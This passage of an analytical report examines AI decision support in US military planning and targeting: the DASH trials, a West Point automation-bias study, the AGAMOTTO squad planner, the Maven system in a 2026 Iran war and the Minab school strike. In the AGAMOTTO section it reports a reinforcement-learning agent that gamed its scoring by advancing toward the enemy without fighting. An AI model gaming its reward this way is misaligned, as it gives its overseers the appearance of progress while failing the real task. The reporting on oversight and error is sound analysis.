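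The comparison in DASH 3 also sets the best software against typical people. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the Air Force, and the release gives a viability score only for the winner. Picking the winner inflates the score. Suppose, using invented figures, that all seven tools were right 90 per cent of the time and that the judges marked 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right is about 76 per cent. The winning tool might therefore score well below 97 per cent if it were used again, though it would still be far ahead of the 48 per cent scored by people.

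The participants were professionals, so the 48 per cent needs explaining. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. Most knew air operations, but one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The unclassified network and data were also unfamiliar. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. Ohlund said that the computer does not forget, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing.

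This is a fair and relevant test, since a war would bring many unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that software would outperform an experienced crew at its usual work. In DASH 1 and DASH 2, where the tasks were narrower, the software only matched people's accuracy.

The winning company had also reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the written guidance so that its software could read them. The "under a minute" figure does not include that work. If the data changed during an operation, someone would have to do the work again. The Air Force has not published how long it took.

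Weather is another weakness of the software. In DASH 2 some of its plans were unworkable. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. In DASH 3 the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund's team reported no hallucinations (made-up outputs) in that trial, but the software's 97 per cent result comes from a test that did not fully cover the weather problem the Air Force had already found.

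### One step of thirteen

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that lead to an executable plan in the Transformational Model, which the Air Force began developing in 2022 to list the decisions involved in changing something on the battlefield. One official gave the example of turning a tank into a pile of rubble, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

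The Air Force has not published times for the other 12 steps, so the software's effect on the total time depends on the times assumed for them. The table uses the earlier rule that step times add up when each step waits for the one before it. In every row, the software cuts the generating step from 19 minutes to one.

| Assumed time for the other 12 steps | Total before | Total after | Time saved |
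|---|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes between them | 38 minutes | 20 minutes | 47% |
| 5 minutes each | 79 minutes | 61 minutes | 23% |
| 19 minutes each | 247 minutes | 229 minutes | 7% |

The whole process would become 90 per cent shorter only if the other 12 steps took no more than a minute in total. The number of steps a model lists doesn't affect how many minutes are saved. Park and colleagues divide planning an operation into only four steps: mission analysis, developing courses of action, analysing them and choosing one.

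The Air Force knows this, and it intends to build tools for the remaining steps. If the three functions it linked in May 2026 each fell from 19 minutes to one while the other ten stayed at 19, the total would drop from 247 minutes to 193, a saving of 22 per cent. Linking the tools might save more, because the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program that passes data directly from one company's tool to the next, which would remove any time people previously spent retyping results between steps. These savings would not shorten the steps after planning, such as an officer's approval, the order to the aircrew and the flight to the target.

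### What checking costs

Ohlund calls the software's output a menu from which the right commander chooses. Somebody then has to read the menu. If people take t seconds to produce their plans, the software takes g seconds, and a person spends c seconds checking each of n plans, the saving is

t − g − nc.

With the DASH 2 times, t is 960 seconds, g is 8 seconds and n is 10. A crew that spends 30 seconds on each plan saves nearly 11 of the 16 minutes. If each plan takes 95 seconds, the crew saves almost no time. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a crew has 300 plans to read for each problem and loses time if it spends more than about three seconds on each.

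This somewhat overstates the extra checking time, because an approving officer would also check a plan written by people. But battle managers who write their own plan already know why they rejected the obvious alternative, while someone handed a finished plan has to work that out. The releases don't report checking time separately, so the value of c is unknown.

According to Collins, the tools in DASH 2 helped by ranking their recommendations and, in most cases, giving reasons for them. A crew could then read only the top three, but they would run the same risk as approvers who check only the top of a target list.

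Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Most people would probably use such a tool this way, as a starting point, and it can help. But it also means the timing ended before the plans were finished. If finishing the remaining fifth of a plan takes a fifth of the original 19 minutes, the whole job takes nearly five minutes, about four times as fast as before. That would be close to the gains from the trials that timed people and software together.

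A crew might also skip the checking. On the DASH 3 scores, three in a hundred of the software's plans would then fail, against 52 in a hundred written by people. For the kind of problem in the trial, that is a serious argument for trusting the best software, but it doesn't hold for the weaker tools. Henley reports that one DASH 2 tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. Without that change, a crew that approved everything would have sent out 30 faulty plans in a hundred.

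The scores also measure only whether a plan would work. The DASH 2 tools took the target as given, so a plan with the right weapon for a launcher would count as a success even if the target was actually a clinic.

### Cadets and bad advice

People who check advice may still accept bad advice or refuse good advice. The most direct evidence from a military setting is the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, which tested aircraft identification rather than planning. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

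Horowitz and Kahn had designed the task for an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which they ran in 2022 and published in 2024. People who knew a little about AI relied on bad advice the most, and those who knew more relied on it less. This pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

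In May 2025 the director of West Point's required introductory course in international relations invited 529 cadets to do the same task, and 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants practiced on five pictures and then judged ten more. Five of the ten were easier, with enough information to work out the answer, and five were harder because something completely hid one feature, so nobody could be sure. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants got no advice and were told that their team could not reach them.

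| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The second row understates how common automation bias was, because its totals seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. The third row covers only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. By that estimate, cadets followed bad advice about one time in 12, and members of the public nearly one time in five. The cadets did better, but in these rounds they could have checked the answer by looking.

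Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that people in both groups are more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the numbers don't support this. The advice was right about half the time, so it was correct in around 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If rejecting advice means keeping a different answer, cadets could have rejected correct advice in 229 of those rounds only if they had started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten. They had got 77 per cent right in practice. Most of the 229 were probably cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but the problem seems larger than that. The experiment provides decent evidence about over-reliance but little about distrust.

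Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. Their example is the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI. The cadets did know more about AI, but knowledge and experience of AI made no measurable difference once the statistical model accounted for being at West Point. (The model looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.) The public's practice score was close to what guessing would produce, and following advice is reasonable for someone who is guessing, but the gap remains after the model adjusts for this. Chatbots also became common in the three years between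 the two surveys, so the cadets may have learned from experience that such software makes mistakes. A larger share of cadets than of the public worried about AI's dangers, and the cadets tended to doubt that AI is more accurate than people.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference. The descriptions carried no information in the experiment, since advisers were right equally often under either one. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater response to the tested adviser as well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life, where a tested system should be better. It matters a great deal whether the DASH figures are right, because an officer who has read that a tool's plans are 97 per cent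 viable will probably rely on it.

The experiment also probably understates the error rates of a planning staff. Comparing three shapes on a silhouette is much easier than checking a plan that involves tankers, jamming and four kinds of aircraft. The harder rounds, in which nobody could verify the answer, were closer to that task, but Kahn and colleagues had to leave them out of the comparison because they could not tell a careless choice from an unlucky one. They also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with software that is consistently highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Hawley had the same worry about Patriot crews, and it would apply to a planning tool that is right 97% of the time.

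Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that one remedy is to design software so that people have to check its output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, so the reasons that the DASH 2 tools gave for their recommendations might not have helped. Checking the output would take more time, and Kahn and colleagues did not measure how long their participants took to weigh the advice. The Air Force could measure this in the next DASH by including a few faulty plans and timing the crews as they look for them.

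### A planner for squad leaders

The DASH tools work from tables of aircraft, weapons and probabilities, but an Army sergeant planning an attack with ten soldiers has to think about walls, ditches and lines of sight. In *AGAMOTTO* (2026), Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point describes a prototype meant to help with that kind of planning. His results are much less favorable than the Air Force's.

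AGAMOTTO connects the Tactical Assault Kit, a map program that American forces already use widely, to a combat simulator. It can simulate a leader's own plan to roughly estimate how long a march will take and at what range shooting might start. This works for one squad following one route, but the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery.

The software can also try to find a plan by reinforcement learning. It makes moves, gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and over many attempts favours the moves that scored well. Corbett gave it the task of destroying an enemy squad in a mock village at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. He ran it for six hours, about as long as a squad or platoon has to plan, on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

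Early attempts ran for more than eight hours. Five later versions of the learning method finished in 155 to 229 minutes, well inside the limit. None of them won, and in four of the five the squad killed nobody.

Corbett thinks the software settled too soon on a mediocre approach, and his scoring table suggests how. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or about 9.5 for a squad of ten. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, and an attempt could run for 5,000 steps, so a squad that kept moving closer without fighting could earn up to 10. Three of the versions averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points with no kills and no losses. Since nothing else in the table earned points, they had probably learned only to walk towards the enemy. Gallitelli warns officers about this kind of mistake, citing Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's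 use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

A better scoring table might fix the problem, but the software would need new training for every village and mission, and a sergeant doesn't have hours to spend adjusting rewards. Corbett would prefer to start the software from the leader's own plan and have it search for improvements, though he has not tested this yet. This may well produce better plans than starting from random moves, but the leader would still have to write the initial plan.

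Corbett has left the effect on leaders' time and workload to a study with real people, which he is still planning.

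## The Maven Smart System: how much faster targeting became

The DASH trials timed software on simulated problems. American forces have used the Maven Smart System in war, against Iran in 2026, but the evidence of how much time it saves is weaker. Maven, built mainly by Palantir, gathers intelligence onto one map, marks possible targets and suggests which weapon to use on each. Its supporters say it lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000 and helped strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Neither figure measures the time from seeing a target to hitting it.

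### From drone video to target lists

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. Satellites added to the backlog. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

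The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search the video first. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Google supplied the early technology but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and Palantir took over. At that stage the software only labelled objects. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, it recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

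Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to connect intelligence analysts with the people who fire weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how he developed the system with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice. In the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020 according to MeriTalk (2024), soldiers practised finding targets and passing them digitally to firing units, while programmers revised the software in 90-day cycles. The change of direction took money the intelligence community had planned to spend on analysis, and some artillery soldiers at first thought the software was useless.

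Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. It draws on more than 150 data sources, according to officials cited in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Users can also ask it questions in ordinary language through a language model.

Cukor has said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is one man's impression, but if he is right, collecting data 14 times as fast would let analysts finish the whole job ten times as fast, even if they analysed the data no faster.

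### One target, step by step

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher beside a warehouse. Public demonstrations and Probasco's account suggest roughly this sequence:

| Step | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around the launcher | None |
| Check | Shows other images and reports of the same place | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Validate | Carries the file to the next desk | Staff decide whether the target is lawful and worth striking |
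| Match | Ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | An officer compares them and picks one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes on the order | A crew fires |
| Assess | Stores the damage report and can draw up a new list | An analyst examines the damage |

This is decision support, since a person acts at every step after the first. The demonstrations don't show how long each person spends, or how often anyone says no. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour because users can check the labels, but it gives no measurement. Confirming that the yellow box contains a launcher also doesn't show who is in the warehouse.

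The map outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). As with Delta's map, this protects a clinic only if somebody has recorded it. According to press reports relayed by The Decoder, the software also suggests weapons based on available stocks and past results, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. A lawyer who sees that assessment before reading the file may find it hard to form an independent opinion.

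### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco's paper, published in August 2024 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which handled urgent targets and had more than 2,000 people.

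Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The paper is about how the Pentagon got the software built, and she says that the details of the system are not its focus. The comparison takes up two sentences, which have no footnote and give figures only for the number of people. They don't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

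The corps fired at practice targets, in exercises that ranged from simple simulations to live rounds, while the Iraq cell worked in a real war, with moving targets and civilians nearby. Twenty people covering a full day in three shifts would have only six or seven on duty at once. The count of 20 also excludes the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers, and at least 21 companies helped develop the system. The paper does not identify the 2,000 people. The figure may include much of a larger headquarters, since it seems unlikely that so many people worked only on urgent targets.

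Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two cells. To measure Maven's own contribution, the corps could run the same exercise with two cells of equal size, one using Maven and one using its older tools, and count correct strikes as well as fast ones.

Later sources stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated it within weeks. By 2026 Tom's Hardware was writing of comparable "targeting output", which is more specific than anything Probasco wrote, and CSIS called the claim the most striking public measure of Maven's gains.

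Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has cited a smaller saving. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites The Economist, he said on a podcast that a classified study had found that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. For a staff of 2,000, that would mean 200 people. The two claims cover different work, so both could be true, but the study is secret and O'Callaghan is describing his own project. Maven very probably saves a lot of labour, but two sentences about an exercise are far too little evidence for a hundredfold saving.

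Probasco also reports the Army's hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour, or 72 seconds for each decision, shared among everyone who handles it. That could be enough if most cases are easy. If 900 of the targets were obvious mistakes and took ten seconds each, the other 100 could have ten and a half minutes of staff time each. But the staff would have to recognise the difficult cases within those ten seconds.

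### A thousand targets in a day

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war at a briefing covered in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. He also said that long-range weapons had hit hundreds of preplanned targets. The Washington Post then linked the total to Maven in a report reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, and its explainer could only assume that the system had played a central part.

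CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, described the operation as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. CSIS gives no earlier count to support its figure, so Cooper's comparison seems safer.

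*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' count for the first 96 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) covers a conference where Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the total for 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average a day | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | General Caine |
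| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | 500 | Defense Department officials |
| After three weeks | no total | 300 to 500 | CSIS, quoted by Newsmax |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | Cameron Stanley |

Over the next three days the average fell to about 330 a day. As in Gaza in 2023, the busiest day was the one planners had the longest to prepare for. A strike every 86 seconds is impressive throughput, but some of those targets may have been on file for years, so the first-day figure is weak evidence of how fast Maven finds new ones.

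Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the intelligence agency that then oversaw much of Maven, said in March that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate it could have listed all 13,000 targets in 13 hours, so something else must have set the pace over the 38 days, such as the checks, the number of aircraft and missiles, or the supply of places worth bombing. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Cooper was telling Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

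### Hours into seconds

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Cooper also said AI cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. He was probably describing steps such as collecting and sorting data. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken of compressing a whole kill chain from hours to seconds. That can't be true of most strikes, because a subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres.

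The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a more believable figure for one step, reporting that commanders can have the software sort and rank targets by type, read the damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. Stanley attributes the earlier delay to people moving detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Software can remove nearly all of that work without harming anyone's judgement, because it only involves copying data such as coordinates.

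Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, gave the clearest timing. He said that intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now takes two or three seconds. An aircraft flying eight kilometres a minute covers 160 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warning could easily have arrived after the crew had flown over the danger. This is one commander's estimate, but he specifies what was delivered and to whom. The gain resembles that from Link 16, since the message travels faster and the crew still decides what to do.

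None of these officials has published the share of targets that were correct. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI does the initial screening, analysts verify the results, and people make the targeting decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval guarantees control when there is so little time to intervene.

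Users can catch some of the errors. During the 18th Airborne Corps' work with Maven, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and got the developers to improve it. Operators also sometimes switched algorithms off, but users could step in only when they noticed a problem. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks after a strike whether the answer was right, because a force then can't tell whether its tools are helping. In late November, nearly nine months after the school in Minab was bombed, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the bombing.

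### Data on the wrong network

The war sped up Maven's spread. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official quoted by Harper. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands from 1 October. Previously, it had licensed only some of them, and only on the military's secret network. The Corps also replaced its manual method of filing situation reports with a Maven application.

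Adding accounts does not give each user more data. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at U.S. Space Command, called adoption the toughest challenge, meaning getting AI into the right "enclave", a closed network for one level of secrecy, and giving it access to the material it needs there. The Marine Corps' new licence likewise covers only the networks that each user may already enter. A Marine whose network lacks a secret report sees a map without it, and may have no sign that anything is missing. In 2025, GAO found nobody working on this classification problem.

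Jananne Swoopes, the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence, wants the operations, logistics, planning and communications staffs to share data quickly. Her account of AI is much more cautious than Cooper's. She said it is beginning to contribute to parts of the targeting process and described using it throughout the cycle as a longer-term goal.

Secrecy also restricts the software. Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and needs secure ones of its own. Maven relied on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted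 that the Pentagon had depended on one supplier and could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work.

### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports U.S. Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that, before any approval, software that ranks the possibilities determines which ones a commander considers. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which an officer can still see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the officer sees one target and never learns that there were others, so training people to be sceptical doesn't help.

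He gives an example from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software was searching hotel cameras for a man, who slipped out by a side door with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority and promoted better matches elsewhere. An analyst found him only by manually rewinding the video after another sensor suggested he had left.

A good reply is that staffs have always filtered what commanders see. In Uruzgan a drone crew decided which of the analysts' messages reached the captain. A controller talking to fighter pilots has time to describe only three aircraft. Without software, nobody watched most drone video. Talbert concedes part of this, calling the institutional pressures old and noting that in American practice the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike.

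The reply shows that filtering can't be the whole objection, and that Maven probably lets commanders see more targets than before. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the staff left out and why. Staffs also differ in what they overlook, while a single model used at many headquarters may overlook the same thing at all of them. An enemy who works out what the model overlooks can hide from them all at once. Talbert cites Chinese exercises in which decoys reportedly drew strikes away from real equipment, though he admits the details are limited.

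He proposes that analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's confidence score, that approvers state in one sentence why a target qualifies, and that questioning a target take no more clicks than approving it. These changes would improve how targets on the list are checked. For targets that never reach the list, he wants doctrine to require software to show alternatives and uncertainty. He would exempt missile defence where seconds matter.

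A force could also measure how many real targets its software filters out. Suppose the software detects 10,000 objects in a day and passes 1,000 to analysts. Staff could examine 200 of the other 9,000, chosen at random. If four were launchers, the software probably filtered out about 180 launchers that day. At two minutes per object, checking the sample would take one analyst less than seven hours.

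## The Minab school strike, 2026

Talbert worries that software drops real targets before anyone sees them. At Minab, a town in southern Iran, American forces instead kept a false target, listing a building as a naval facility for years after it had become a school. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News, an American outlet, reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.

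The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything about the cause comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets. The physical evidence is firmer, and includes commercial satellite images that anyone can look at. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

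### A note in the wrong system

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that the dividing walls were complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

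American planners develop targets from the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. GAO, the congressional auditor, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. These problems did not begin with AI, since some of the target data American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old.

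In 2019 an intelligence analyst reviewing possible future targets in Iran noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database, and the remarks never reached commanders, according to people familiar with the inquiry quoted in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), another Bloomberg report. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the record.

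The missing connection explains why the first warning got lost, but not why later reviewers who looked at the building again either saw nothing odd or did not update the record. It is unclear how much the analyst wrote. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about changes at the site, which could mean that the analyst identified a school or only noted a new wall and gate.

Accounts differ on how old the planners' information was. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, which would fit an image taken before the compound was divided. According to The Decoder, The New York Times put the age of the imagery at seven years. An image from 2019 would probably have shown the walls and the pitch. Both accounts could be right if the file combined an old description with a newer image. In that case, the planners already had evidence of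 the school, and more recent images would have helped only if somebody had examined them without assuming the old description was still correct.

### Where someone could have caught it

The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks of the strike that officers at U.S. Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Later reporting found several points between the old record and the launch where the error could have been discovered.

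| Chance to catch the error | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's 2019 remarks and later reviews | Nobody changed the database | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg |
| Updating old records before the war | Analysts began with mobile and more dangerous targets | Unnamed sources, to CNN |
| Warnings that records were out of date | Senior commanders approved strikes anyway | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
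| Staff building the target list | Some expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None of them looked at the site | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Unclear whether it took place | Bloomberg, as The Decoder relays it |

According to CNN's sources, the targeting databases marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. In the most serious allegation, two of the three sources said that commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the school strike. News accounts based on the CNN report differ on what form the warnings took. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) describes alerts within the target-development software, whereas Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes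 messages to senior officers about the whole target list. The difference matters because an officer who dismissed an alert on the Minab record made a decision about that building, while one who set aside a general message may never have considered it.

An invented example shows why a general warning is easy to override. Suppose 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets are labelled "out of date", and five of those 500 are no longer military sites. Each labelled target then has a 99 per cent chance of still being a military site. The earlier calculation about a launcher beside a clinic treated a mistake as 20 times as bad as a success was good, so a strike needed a 95 per cent chance of being right. By that standard, the commander would approve strikes on all 500 targets, including the five that are no longer military sites.

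Besides striking or cancelling, a commander can have the records checked. At half an hour each, 500 checks take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. At five hours each, the longest vetting time the Washington Post reported in Israel, they would take 250 analysts the same ten-hour day. A command planning a major war could easily assign 25 analysts, but assigning 250 would be a real strain, and the analysts had to deal with records for thousands of sites.

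They dealt with mobile missile launchers and aircraft first, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which also draws on CNN. That order made sense for protecting American troops, since a launcher can move in an hour and fire at them. But nobody had a deadline for the fixed sites. A building's use can change, and checking a new image once a year would probably have been enough to catch the change at Minab. By December 2025, surveillance showed dozens of people in the courtyard.

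### What staff expected of Maven

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The source of that expectation is unclear. The school's record was entered into Maven with its old classification, and the school appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

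Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in it, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract specifies.

Palantir's answer is probably correct as a matter of contract, but it doesn't settle whether the software contributed, because the danger came from staff who saw no warning and concluded that something had checked the record. This differs a little from the automation bias in the West Point experiment, where cadets received a wrong answer they could reject. Staff at Central Command saw nothing on the screen that prompted them to disagree.

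Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the databases already labelled the records as out of date, staff did not need Maven to detect that. The labels may not have carried over into Maven, so its users saw no warning. Or they may have carried over, and the staff who expected help worked separately from the commanders who disregarded the warnings. The first problem would be simple to fix, and Central Command's records of what each user saw should show which explanation is right.

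Staff used to need hours to assemble proposed targets and judge how each served the operation's aims, and people involved in the review said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. That time did not include updating the records, which still required analysts with new images. The hypothetical approval queue was also held up by a slower human step, but here the order for an overwhelming first day set a deadline, and the list went forward before the checks were finished.

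### Ten people, then one

The Pentagon had built up specialist teams to prevent this kind of mistake. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, it began a programme in 2022 of deeper planning before attacks, including maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to the ProPublica investigation *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). About 200 people had worked on it. Central Command's team fell from ten to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

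Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that the cuts were one reason and that planners had also decided not to involve the team. Such reviews were never required, but they had become routine.

If each review took half an hour, ten people working ten hours a day could have covered 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would have needed fifty. The half-hour is a guess, and the full job, which includes designing less dangerous strikes, takes longer. If the planners had sent the list a week ahead, a full team might have taken a first look at every target, and could easily have covered the fixed sites that the analysts had not reached.

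These specialists also started with a different question. An analyst checking whether a record is still correct compares the building with its description, and a two-storey block beside a naval base may seem to match. A specialist mapping the civilians around the base has to find the nearest school. Nobody asked that kind of question in Uruzgan either. Officials cited by Bloomberg thought it unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but that judgement covers many operations, and some of those officials had presumably worked on the programme.

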